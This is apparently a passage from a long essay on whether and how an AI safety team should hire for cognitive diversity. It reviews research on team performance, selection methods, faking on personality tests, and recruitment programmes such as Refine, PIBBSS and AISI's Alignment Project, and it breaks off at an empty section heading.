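Ordinary selection methods predict individual job performance much better than measured cognitive diversity predicts team performance. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues published revised estimates for common methods. The correlation with job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which all applicants answer the same questions and interviewers score them by the same standard, and 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job.

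A rough calculation can convert a gain in individual performance into a gain in team performance. Suppose a team's performance is the average of its ten members' performance, and each member's performance is unrelated to the others'. If the manager interviews four applicants and hires the one with the highest score, the hire can be expected to perform about 0.43 standard deviations better than an applicant picked at random. This raises the team's average by a tenth of that, or 0.043 individual standard deviations. Averages of ten people vary less than individuals do, with a standard deviation about 0.32 times as large, so the team's performance rises by about 0.14 of its own standard deviation.

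| Basis for the hire | Expected gain in team performance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Best of four on a structured interview | 0.14 |
| Best of four on a work sample | 0.11 |
| Raises diversity by one standard deviation, correlation 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Raises diversity by one standard deviation, correlation 0.020 | 0.02 |

The first two figures are probably too high for real teams, whose performance also depends on leadership, funding and luck. One hire may also change a team's diversity by much less than a standard deviation. Still, the average results suggest that it would be a mistake to pass over a clearly stronger applicant for one who would add more cognitive diversity. In *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, a dissertation that combines results from many studies, Qu (2024) likewise found that members' cognitive ability had the most robust relationship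 with team performance, while personality had small ones.

### From companies to research groups

Top management teams supplied 43% of the data in the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, and their performance is often measured by company profits. Research and development teams are the most like an AI safety team. Among them, the average correlation between diversity and performance, across all types of diversity, was 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams. Job-related diversity, not cognitive diversity, accounted for most of the difference. This slightly favors the accident investigator over the economist, although both correlations are small and a corporate laboratory may develop products more than it tests ideas.

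Studies of published science have much larger samples. In *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) analyzed 6.6 million medical papers and found that papers by mixed-gender teams were more novel and had more impact than papers by same-gender teams of the same size. The pattern held among papers by the same researchers, so better scientists joining mixed teams doesn't fully explain it. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure how team members thought, and medical researchers may choose their collaborators differently for their most promising projects.

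The benefit may also depend on which part of the research a team is doing. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, summarizes earlier research as showing that diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, and that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Errors in estimates can cancel out if people make different mistakes. An AI safety team might therefore benefit from members who think differently when forecasting how soon a danger will appear, and from the strongest mathematician it can find when it needs a proof.

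Mixing every team might make a whole field less varied. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) used a computer model of people solving problems in a network. Mixing people of different abilities worked best throughout, but in the long run it was better to keep people with similar knowledge together, because this preserved differences across the network. By that logic, a funder might prefer one team of economists and one of computer scientists to two mixed teams. Nobody has tested the model's result on AI safety organizations.

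### Why hiring for difference could have another effect

Most of the correlations come from comparing existing teams at one point in time. As in the example of teams with more women, good management could explain both the diversity and the results. Success could also cause diversity, as when a successful team expands and hires its first economist. Struggling teams may also bring in outsiders, which would bias the correlation downward.

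Many members of the diverse teams in these studies were presumably hired because they were good at the job, and happened to differ from their colleagues. A manager who deliberately hires for difference may accept less ability, and the new hire's colleagues may know it. The correlation between diversity and performance in existing teams doesn't reflect the effects of either.

Wallrich and colleagues argue that the lack of large correlations is still informative, because a strong effect should have produced some. That seems right for the proxies they mostly had to rely on, but less convincing for beliefs about AI risk, which those studies didn't measure.

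Experiments would answer the question better, but they are rare and mostly take place in artificial laboratory settings. A test on real teams would need about 780 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, but only about 600 people worked in technical AI safety in 2025.

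## Choosing a candidate for what they add to a team

Cognitive diversity has only a small average effect on performance, but a particular team can still lack something it needs. To fill the gap, the manager has to estimate each applicant's marginal contribution, meaning the team's score with the applicant minus its score without them. The contribution depends on the team as much as on the applicant.

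Suppose a survey asks, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether misuse of AI is a greater danger than loss of control. The nine researchers average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.67, and the engineer who disagrees with them answers 6. Hiring the engineer would raise the standard deviation to 1.36. At another organization, where nine researchers average 6 with the same standard deviation, hiring the same engineer would lower it to 0.63.

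### What a test of individuals can miss

Most selection methods score each applicant in isolation. *Team Performance with Test Scores* (Kleinberg and Raghu, 2015) shows mathematically when hiring the top scorers produces a good team.

Whether to choose candidates by their average individual performance depends on how the team produces value. If the team's output is the sum of its members' outputs, testing each person's average performance works perfectly. If only the team's best result counts, as in a contest, the same test can fail badly. Suppose one kind of researcher always produces projects worth 1.1, while another produces projects worth 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. The second kind averages 1, so the first scores higher on the test. But if each member of a team of ten does one project, the best result is worth 1.1 for a team of the first kind and, on average, about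 9.6 for a team of the second.

For contests, Kleinberg and Raghu propose testing "potential", which is the best result a person could expect from as many attempts as the team has members. On that test, the two kinds of researcher score 1.1 and 9.6. They prove that the best possible team is never more than 30 times as good as the one this test selects, however large the team. This guarantee is loose, but choosing people by their average result can fall further short as the team grows, without limit.

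When a team's value is the number of different perspectives its members have, no test that scores people individually can guarantee, even loosely, that the top scorers will make a good team. Suppose applicants come in groups of 11. Each group has its own set of 11 perspectives, and each member has ten of them. Ten people from one group have 11 perspectives between them, while ten people from ten different groups have 100. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that for any such test, there is some pool of applicants in which the ten top scorers all come from one group, even though the pool includes people from ten groups. The test can't prevent this because a person's score doesn't depend on who else is on the team.

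This is a worst case, and the paper contains no data on real applicants, but it does support judging applicants by what they would add to the current team. If an employer fills posts one at a time, always with the person who adds the most new perspectives, the final team will have at least 63% of the highest number possible. For a single vacancy, that person is the best choice by this standard. However, it is difficult to find out which perspectives an applicant has.

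### A procedure and three finalists

The manager could proceed in five steps:

1. Write down what knowledge or viewpoint the team is missing, before reading any applications.
2. Measure how much of it the nine researchers already have.
3. Set a minimum standard of competence, and reject applicants who fall below it.
4. Score what each finalist would add to the nine.
5. Combine that score with the finalist's score for ability, using a weight chosen in advance.

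Suppose the team is about to build a system that monitors AI agents for dangerous behavior, and the manager worries that its nine members would all overlook the same weaknesses. Each member privately lists ways the system could fail, and the manager merges the lists. Applicants then do a work sample marked out of 10 and need at least 6 to continue. The engineer who likes detailed plans scores 5 and is eliminated.

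The other three applicants also list possible failures. Each scores one point, up to ten, for every serious failure missing from the team's list. The dissenting engineer scores two, the economist six and the accident investigator nine. If the team already had an accident investigator, this last applicant would probably lose most of those nine points.

| | Engineer | Economist | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
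| Work sample | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| New failures found | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Total, with 10% weight on new failures | **8.3** | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Total, with 30% weight | 6.9 | **7.4** | 6.9 |
| Total, with 50% weight | 5.5 | 7.0 | **7.5** |

The engineer gets the job if the weight is below 20%, the economist if it is between 20% and 40%, and the investigator if it is above 40%. Because the weight can change who gets the job, the manager should choose it before seeing the scores.

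The weights can also be misleading. Giving new failures a weight of 30% and the work sample 70% seems to strongly favor ability, but it leaves the engineer and the investigator tied. They differ by seven points on new failures and only three on the work sample, and 30% of seven equals 70% of three.

The manager could instead ignore differences in ability above the minimum and hire whoever adds the most to the team. The manager would then hire the investigator if the minimum is 6 and the economist if it is 7 or 8.

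The evidence on team performance suggests giving cognitive diversity a small weight in most cases. By the rough calculation used earlier for interviews, a work-sample score one standard deviation higher predicts team performance about 0.10 standard deviations higher. The same increase in a team's cognitive diversity predicts a gain of about 0.02. If the manager expressed both scores in standard deviations, that five-to-one ratio would put about one-sixth of the weight on diversity. But the 0.02 is an average, and a team has more reason than most to choose a higher weight if it is about to build a monitoring system and has found that its members all overlook the same failures.

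### Why a shortlist makes measures less reliable

Finalists are usually more alike than applicants in general, because they have all passed the same filters. This makes it harder to measure how they differ.

A belief questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 among all applicants has an error variance of 0.20 on a standardized scale. If the standard deviation of scores on the shortlist is 0.6 times that of all applicants, the total variance falls to 0.36 but the error variance stays the same, so the reliability among finalists is 1 − 0.20/0.36, or about 0.44. *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives this formula for cases where people were selected on something other than the measure itself, such as a work sample.

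The lower reliability makes the ranking of finalists much less certain. If real differences and errors both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two people is actually the better one on the trait measured about 85% of the time for randomly chosen applicants, but 73% of the time for finalists. With three people, the chance that the top scorer is actually the highest is nearly 80% for applicants and about 62% for finalists, compared with 33% for a random guess. The gaps between finalists also look bigger than they are. If a finalist scores one point above the shortlist's average, the best estimate of the real difference is 0.44 points.

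The same narrowing weakens a test's correlation with job performance. In an example from the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), a correlation of 0.60 fell to about 0.40 when only the top half of scorers remained. Narrowing also makes reliability harder to estimate. In simulations by Fife, Mendoza and Terry, estimates lost more precision than the smaller number of people could explain.

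The manager would need about five times as many comparable questions to get back to a reliability of 0.80 among the finalists. It may be easier to shortlist people who differ more from each other. If the standard deviation of scores on the shortlist were 1.3 times that of the applicants, the same questionnaire would have a reliability of 0.88 among the finalists.

### Getting unfamiliar applicants onto the shortlist

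Employers tend to interview people who resemble their past successful hires, so they learn little about anyone else. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), Li, Raymond and Bergman tested a hiring algorithm designed to avoid this. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company, which rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone.

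They compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. The first, conventional algorithm learned from past interviews to predict which applicants the company would hire, and selected those with the best chances. The second made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants whose characteristics were rare in the past data. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted 20% chance of being hired. If the one with the familiar background gets a bonus of four points and the one with the unusual background gets 16, the second gets the interview. Whether or not the company then hires that person, the algorithm will make better predictions about similar applicants.

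| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24% |
| Exploring algorithm without data on race, ethnicity or gender | Slightly below 27% | 14% |
| Conventional algorithm with a quota | About 10% | Close to the share of applicants |

The exploring algorithm was nearly as good as the conventional one at finding people the company would hire, and it selected a much more varied group. Li and colleagues think the quota did badly because applications arrived continuously, so the quota forced the algorithm to pick a fixed mix from each small batch, regardless of who was in it.

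The company did not use either algorithm to choose applicants. It had interviewed only some of the people the algorithms would have selected, so Li and colleagues estimated results for the rest from similar applicants it had interviewed. "Quality" here means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings, too few to show convincingly whether the algorithms found better workers.

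A more basic limitation for the manager is that the bonus rewards candidates for differing from past applicants, which may not mean differing from the nine. The study measured race, ethnicity and gender, but not how anyone thought. A small AI safety organization also has too little data to copy the method. Even after learning from 2,617 interviewed applicants, the conventional algorithm initially ranked a hired applicant above a rejected one only 64% of the time.

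The manager could still apply the principle by reserving one or two interviews for strong applicants from backgrounds the organization has never hired from, and recording how they do. An interview costs far less than a bad hire. This would help mainly if the organization keeps hiring, because part of the benefit is what it learns for later hires.

*Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) applies a related idea to hiring in stages, where an employer uses a cheap screening to decide who gets an expensive interview. Its algorithms choose a group instead of judging each person separately. In simulations with data from a large computer science graduate program, the algorithms made better selections than the existing process or reduced spending on interviews.

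### Applicants who supply the view an employer wants

If the advertisement asks for someone who "thinks differently", applicants can fake this by reading the team's papers, working out what its members believe and disagreeing with it. An ordinary personality test is harder to fake because applicants have to guess what the employer wants.

Faking was common before AI made it easier. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by a test publisher, cites research from 2011 in which 32% of people admitted exaggerating their good qualities on questionnaires and 15% admitted giving false answers. In more recent surveys, 29% to 38% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI to help with a recruitment assessment.

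In *Can a computer outfake a human*, Phillips and Robie gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other AI systems two personality tests, one fairly easy for people to fake and one harder. According to Hogrefe, this study and a second by the same researchers found that AI models given a job description generally produced more desirable profiles than students trying to fake. The models did less well on some traits, such as integrity. In a 2025 study, ChatGPT did not consistently fake better than people, but after the researchers told it about the checks for faking, one of them could no longer distinguish it from human fakers.

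Models have improved greatly since these studies, so the manager should assume that any applicant can get convincing questionnaire answers from one. Situational judgment tests, in which applicants give the best response to a problem at work, may not solve this, because a model can read a scenario as easily as a statement about personality.

Forced-choice tests, which make people choose between statements that sound equally good, are a partial defense against faking. In a graded version, people also indicate how strongly they prefer their choice. The University of Illinois' *New research points to better way to assess noncognitive abilities* (2023) reports that the graded version gave more reliable scores than a simple choice between two statements and was harder to fake than ordinary rating scales.

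Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested the graded version on nine language models. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the models' scores consistently shifted far toward the desirable answers. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between two similarly desirable statements in each of 30 pairs, and the scores still largely reflected the personalities the models were playing.

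Those pairs would not stop someone from faking an unusual opinion. Okada and colleagues matched the statements for how desirable they are in adults generally, but an applicant to this team wants to seem different from nine particular people. The manager would need pairs that were equally unusual on the team and equally attractive to it. Nobody seems to have written such a test for AI safety. Reducing faking on average also doesn't guarantee a fairer ranking, because some applicants may still exaggerate more than others.

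Scales designed to detect people who fake flattering answers on personality tests also tend to give high scores to people who really are conscientious and agreeable. Hogrefe reports that using these scales to correct personality scores has not improved predictions of job performance, and has sometimes made them worse.

### Tasks closer to the work

A useful objection is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer saying that one often objects. The manager could therefore ask finalists to do something the team would value from a new colleague, and compare the results with what the nine produced. No published study appears to have tested whether any of the following tasks predicts how much cognitive diversity a new hire will add.

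| Task | What the manager compares | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critique the team's research plan | Objections the nine did not raise | Work samples in general predict individual job performance |
| List ways a project could fail | Serious failures missing from the team's list | None for hiring; a proposal |
| Submit past writing | Causal claims and forecasts that conflict with the team's | AI models can extract arguments accurately from interview summaries |
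| Make forecasts and explain them | Probabilities and reasons that differ from the team's | Forecasts about the near future can be scored for accuracy |

The critique has the best support, because it is a kind of work sample. The correlation of 0.33 between work samples and job performance is evidence that such tasks can identify capable people, but it doesn't show that someone who raises an unusual objection in an interview will keep doing so after being hired. The critique also favors applicants who already know the field, so an economist from outside it may need a day to read the background papers.

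Listing failures gives the clearest comparison with the team because everyone answers the same question. But a simple count would reward an applicant for writing down 50 trivial problems, so someone has to decide which ones are serious. If the nine team members do this, they may dismiss the problems their shared assumptions led them to overlook. Two outsiders who don't know who wrote which list would be better judges. The manager could also ask a current AI model for possible failures and give no credit for anything on its list. That would remove the easiest way to cheat and exclude ideas the team could get without hiring anyone.

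Applicants can't easily tailor their past writing to the job if they published it before the advertisement appeared. An engineer who has argued for three years that misuse is the main danger probably believes it. However, a person's views may have changed since they wrote. Hogrefe recommends asking for information that an employer can verify. For example, the manager could ask applicants to describe a time they opposed their team's plan, then ask a former colleague what happened.

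Applicants can fake forecasts as easily as any other answer. Someone who gives a 55% chance to a disaster that the nine think very unlikely might have thought about it for years or might have picked the number that morning. The manager can learn more by asking what would change the applicant's mind, then describing some relevant evidence and seeing whether the forecast moves in a way that fits that answer. Forecasts that resolve within a few months would give some evidence of the applicant's accuracy, but usually too late to help fill the vacancy.

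Even a good task gives limited information if an applicant does it only once. Two research plans would give a more dependable result than one, and a short paid project would show whether the applicant's disagreements help the team's work.

To find out whether any of these tasks works, an employer would need to record finalists' scores and later measure what the people it hired contributed. Detecting a correlation of 0.33 with reasonable confidence would take about 70 hires. An organization with ten researchers could take decades to hire that many, so several organizations would need to use the same task and pool their results.

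## Attempts to recruit people who think differently

No employers appear to have pooled records in this way, but several organizations have tried to recruit people who think differently, and some have published what happened. None of the attempts below had a comparison group, so the evidence is mostly the organizers' own accounts.

### Refine

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran a three-month program called Refine for people who wanted to do conceptual alignment research (work on what the alignment problem is and what could solve it). Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) says the aim was to produce researchers with "radically different agendas". The organizer looked for resourceful people with "unorthodox shapes of minds", which could mean an unusual cognitive style, unusual beliefs or both.

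Applicants filled in a form and did a work task. Looking back, the organizer listed four traits that such a program needs to select for: wanting to start on conceptual alignment soon, coping with the strains of independent research, generating ideas, and learning from mistakes. Most participants had done well on these. But someone could have all four traits and still think much like established alignment researchers.

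Refine chose five people from two continents, none of them British or American. But four had already been closely involved with alignment or had thought about it a great deal on their own, so the group would have looked more varied by nationality than by what its members had read.

By the end, two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first. The organizer scored this as zero out of five. By other standards Refine did well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and all of them said the program had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

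Zero out of five is weak evidence that the approach can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Three months is also a short time to develop one.

The organizer attributes the result to where Refine advertised. It used websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists (a community interested in improving reasoning, from which much of AI safety grew), so the applicants were alike in many ways. According to Conjecture, the program was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. A manager who advertises the tenth post only where the nine researchers found their own jobs will probably have the same problem, however good the interview tasks are.

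Conjecture did not plan a second group. The organizer had also come to doubt the goal, because recruiting people in the hope that they will find new directions leaves someone else to answer the hard question of which directions are needed.

### PIBBSS

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship started the same summer with a target that is much easier to check. It pairs researchers from fields that study such behavior with mentors who work on AI alignment. Selectors have used CVs, personal statements, research proposals and interviews.

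The 2022 fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS gives the fellows' approximate backgrounds:

| Field | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | 5 |
| Physics and complex systems | 4 |
| Neuroscience and cognitive science | 4 |
| Biology | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

These figures give a Blau index of 0.82, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven categories. PIBBSS therefore got the variety of disciplines it wanted. However, it attracted few people from law, political theory and similar subjects, which the organizers called a missed opportunity.

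It is harder to tell what the variety achieved. The organizers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that the program made a significant difference to 12. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six of those said it was better. Mentors reported gaining new perspectives and specific insights from fellows, which is the closest any of these programs comes to evidence that a newcomer changed how an existing researcher thinks. But the mentors had volunteered, four did not answer the survey, and nobody recorded their views beforehand.

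The fellowship also had trouble connecting other fields to work on current AI systems. Organizers found that a biologist, for example, needed to know more machine learning than the program had managed to teach before they could apply ideas from evolution to how models are trained. In 2023 one fellow concluded that methods from computational neuroscience do not transfer directly to interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and that some may be of no use there. An AI safety team that hires from a distant field will probably need months to connect the new hire's expertise to its work.

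In *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan report on the 18 fellows of 2023, who had about three more years of research experience on average than the first group. The organizers thought the 2023 fellows did considerably better research and that more of them went on to work on AI risk. Since seniority, the program's structure and the in-person residency had all changed, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. Most projects again drew on natural systems rather than social ones. A clear exception was a law professor's paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, a subject a team of computer scientists might never have taken up.

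The 2024 fellows were more senior still, and more of their projects used current AI models. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* describes how Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied "features", the patterns inside a model that researchers try to match to concepts. Clarke found that some features tend to appear together, which matters for methods that examine them one at a time. A mentor placed one of the program's interpretability papers at about the 70th percentile for the field. That is a good result for newcomers, but the ranking reflects the field's existing standards, and a paper can score well on those without being unusual. PIBBSS regarded balance among research directions as its usual strength and planned to restore more of it.

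The program has continued to grow. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended about $1.7 million for the 2025 fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). Another group of about 20 was due to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS invited applications from people in linguistics, media studies, political theory and the humanities as well as the sciences. It has more than 73 alumni, some now at AI companies and in government. Their careers show that people from other disciplines can enter the field, but not whether the teams they joined now think differently.

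### Government money for outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried something similar on a larger scale. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. When it called for applications in *The Alignment Project*, AISI sought expertise from people who "may have never considered this topic before". In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, advertised a related conference to mathematicians and software verification experts, including those new to AI safety. AISI also says it deliberately chose research areas for the project that the AI safety community underrates.

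Irving and Lau's *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, based on a talk Irving gave in October 2025, argues that an untried approach to alignment has a better chance of mattering than it would in a mature field, because people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. Irving and Lau compare this with cryptography, where a few ideas about operations that are easy to do and hard to reverse made secure communication between strangers possible. They accept that all of the project's bets could fail, but think good evidence of how hard alignment is would still be worth having. They also recommend describing alignment problems in the language of each discipline, so that an economist or a physicist can see where their methods apply. A manager writing a job advertisement could likewise describe the work in the language of each discipline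 they hope to recruit from.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Assessors scored each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. None of these criteria directly rewards being new to the field, and "relevance" may favor people who already know it.

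One grant went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect behavior. The group plans to examine, among other things, how designers could influence an AI system by deciding what it remembers and forgets. Economists routinely analyze what each party knows, so this question comes fairly naturally to them. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The announcement lists mathematics, economics and cognitive science among the grantees' fields, but doesn't include the number of grantees who were new to alignment.

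The announcement promised a second round in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page later said that a similar program was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the funded research. Most recipients will stay in their own departments, so the project could make the field more varied without changing any existing team.

Some calls merely allow outsiders to apply. OpenAI (2026) welcomed people from social science, cybersecurity and privacy to a new safety fellowship, but said it would put research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of particular credentials. These criteria are reasonable for choosing researchers and may produce a varied group, but they don't select for variety.

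### "True cognitive diversity" in Downing Street

On January 2, 2020, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, published a blog post inviting people to work in government. MoneyWeek's *Dominic Cummings* quotes its call for "true cognitive diversity". Policy Magazine's *Wanted* quotes a passage in which Cummings contrasted this with what he called "drivel" about identity and diversity from humanities graduates of Oxford and Cambridge.

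The post advertised for data scientists, software developers and economists, and also, as Personnel Today reported, for "super talented weirdos", people who had not been to university and "true wild cards". An employer can test professional skills and check whether someone has a degree, but the post gave no way to tell which wild cards would be useful.

Applicants wrote to a private Gmail address. Cummings said he could "bin" recruits within weeks if they didn't fit, but Downing Street distanced itself from the claim. According to the BBC, a civil servants' union objected that the government already recruited people for what they could do, not what they believed.

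According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people and their connections, the drive reportedly led to several short-term appointments, including those of Baroness Wolf, a member of the House of Lords, and Vernon Gibson, a professor. Both may have brought knowledge that Downing Street lacked, but neither was an obvious misfit.

A third recruit was Andrew Sabisky. *This isn’t the end for Dominic Cummings’ Whitehall shake-up* (Woodcock, 2020) describes him as a self-styled superforecaster, apparently hired as a contractor for an unnamed project. He resigned in mid-February, less than seven weeks after the blog post, when journalists reported his earlier comments about race, intelligence and eugenics. *Downing Street under fire over hiring of aide* (The Irish Times) reported that Downing Street came under pressure to explain how he had come to work there.

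Sabisky had expressed these views before the appointment, so a check of his past writing would probably have found them. The attempt to avoid normal civil service recruitment may have removed the stage at which someone would have made that check. One resignation is little evidence about the other recruits, and there seems to be no published evaluation of whether any of them changed a decision. A political office also attracts more publicity than a research team, so the case only partly applies to research hiring. But advertising for unusual people doesn't remove the need for a minimum standard in either setting.

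### The demand that Harvard audit viewpoints

The US administration went further in a letter to Harvard University on April 11, 2025. Among many other demands, it told Harvard to hire an outside party, acceptable to the government, to audit students, faculty, staff and leaders for "viewpoint diversity". Each department had to be diverse on its own. A department that failed would have to hire a "critical mass" of new faculty with other viewpoints. If its existing faculty seemed unable to do that, a related department would take over its hiring.

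The letter didn't define what counts as a viewpoint, specify which questions the auditor should ask or set a passing score. Those choices could decide the result. Ten economists in one department might divide evenly between the two main political parties but agree about almost everything in economics, while ten in another might all vote the same way but disagree about what causes inflation. An auditor who asked only about party would call the first department diverse and the second uniform. Even with an agreed question, the auditor would need to choose whether to measure separation or variety.

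The letter also told Harvard to abolish hiring practices that work as "ideological litmus tests". It did not explain how a department could recruit a critical mass of people whose viewpoints were missing without finding out what applicants believed. Faculty would also have had a strong reason to misreport their views, since their department could lose control of its hiring if they answered honestly.

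Harvard rejected the demands on April 14, and the administration froze about $2.2 billion in research grants the same day. Harvard sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and violated the university's right to free speech. The administration appealed in December. Because Harvard refused to commission the audit, the episode produced no viewpoint measure that another employer could copy and no evidence about how such hiring affects research.

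### Verifying the difference and its effects

The attempts differed most in whether selectors could confirm that a recruit had the difference they wanted.

| Case | Difference sought | Could selectors verify it beforehand? | Evidence that colleagues' thinking changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | New research agendas | Hardly, as the agendas did not exist yet | None reported |
| PIBBSS | Discipline | Yes, from degrees and publications | Some mentors' comments |
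| Alignment Project | Discipline and approach | Mostly, from careers and proposals | Too early |
| Downing Street | Skills, background and ways of thinking | Skills and background only | None reported |
| Harvard | Viewpoint | Not without an agreed measure | No hiring took place under the demand |

PIBBSS probably reached its target more often than Refine partly because its target, people from unfamiliar disciplines, was easier to identify. But an unfamiliar discipline is only a proxy for unfamiliar ideas, and a physicist who joins an AI safety program may soon work on the same problems as everyone else.

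A fellowship could compare its fellows with applicants it nearly accepted. If PIBBSS tracked 20 people in each group and found that 60% of the fellows and 30% of the rejected applicants later did original safety work, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. With 50 people in each group, the same difference would easily be significant. PIBBSS had about 50 fellows in its first three years combined.

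That would test how the program affects its fellows. To test how a newcomer affects a team, the manager could ask the nine researchers to rank the ten most important research questions before the new member starts and again a year later. If the rankings changed, the manager could ask each researcher why and see whether anyone mentioned the newcomer.

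## How diversity is lost after hiring

Suppose the manager hires the engineer who thinks the nine researchers are worried about the wrong risk. Two years later, the engineer may have resigned or come to agree with the nine. Or they may still disagree but get most of their ideas from the same AI model as everyone else. The team would lose the difference it hired for in all three cases, but each case has a different remedy.

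### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that the people in an organization grow more alike because of who joins and who leaves. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes his claim that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". His theory is known as attraction–selection–attrition, after its three stages.

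People first apply to organizations whose members seem similar to themselves. An AI safety organization that publishes only on loss of control will mostly get applications from people who worry about it. Current members then choose among the applicants and tend to favor those who resemble them. As newcomers and colleagues get to know each other, those who turn out to be different may feel uncomfortable, or their colleagues may press them to leave. Schneider's theory was about personality, interests and values, so applying it to beliefs about AI is an extension.

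*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations and found that personality differed between organizations, and between industries, by more than chance would explain. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) studied 6,582 people and found that personalities were similar within occupations as well as within organizations. The nine may therefore be alike partly because they are all research engineers.

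Ployhart, Weekley and Baughman (2006), in *The structure and function of human capital emergence*, studied service employees and distinguished a workforce's average personality from how much personalities varied within it. Jobs and organizations with more varied personalities often had lower satisfaction and performance. Dissatisfaction could be one reason people who differ from their colleagues leave.

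These studies measured each workforce only once. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, point out that such data can show that organizations differ, but not that the people inside them are becoming more alike. They instead tracked employees over time at three South Korean companies in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals. Personalities became more similar, especially in extraversion, and selection contributed more to this than attraction or attrition did. Three companies are a small sample, but the result suggests that the manager's own interviews could reduce variety more than resignations do.

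### Who leaves

The best evidence on turnover in small teams comes from *Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991), a study of top management teams at 93 banking companies. The teams averaged about seven members. Differences in age, education and career explained 22% of the variation in how many members a team lost over three years. How far individual executives differed from their teammates explained only 4% of the variation in who left, beyond what age explained, although those who had studied a different subject or had different experience outside banking were somewhat more likely to leave. The records did not distinguish resignations from dismissals.

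In *Birds, Birds, Birds*, Hirsch, Jahn and Zwick studied large German manufacturing plants from 1975 to 2016. They found that workers moved to other jobs less often when more of their colleagues resembled them in sex, nationality, education, age or tenure. The plant's overall diversity mattered little. If the same is true of research teams, a member who differs from the rest in these ways is more likely to leave than the others are.

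Other studies found less of an effect. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no significant relationship between leaving and similarity of personality. *Do People Make the Place?* reports on people who had job offers from the same two organizations. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organization and those who chose the other.

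Researchers have to measure the same people more than once to separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of people changing. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, used a German survey that measured thousands of workers' personalities four times between 2005 and 2017. They added up the differences between two people's answers to 15 questions to get a distance from 0 to 90. The average distance between two workers was about 23.

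People in the same occupation became slightly more alike, both because some people left and because the personalities of those who stayed changed. Among people who started in the same occupation in 2013, two who stayed until 2017 were 22.5 points apart on average, while someone who stayed and someone who left were 22.8 points apart. Personality change had an effect of about the same size. Between 2005 and 2009, two people who stayed in the same occupation ended up about half a point closer than two people in very different occupations, after allowing for how similar they were at the start.

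These results are for occupations rather than employers, and opinions about AI probably change more easily than personality does. How much people's values change may depend on how much else in their lives changes. In *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues found that people's values adapted most clearly to a new setting after they migrated, which changes more of a person's life than the other transitions studied. An engineer who moves abroad for the job and lives with colleagues might change more than one who doesn't move.

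### A team of 20

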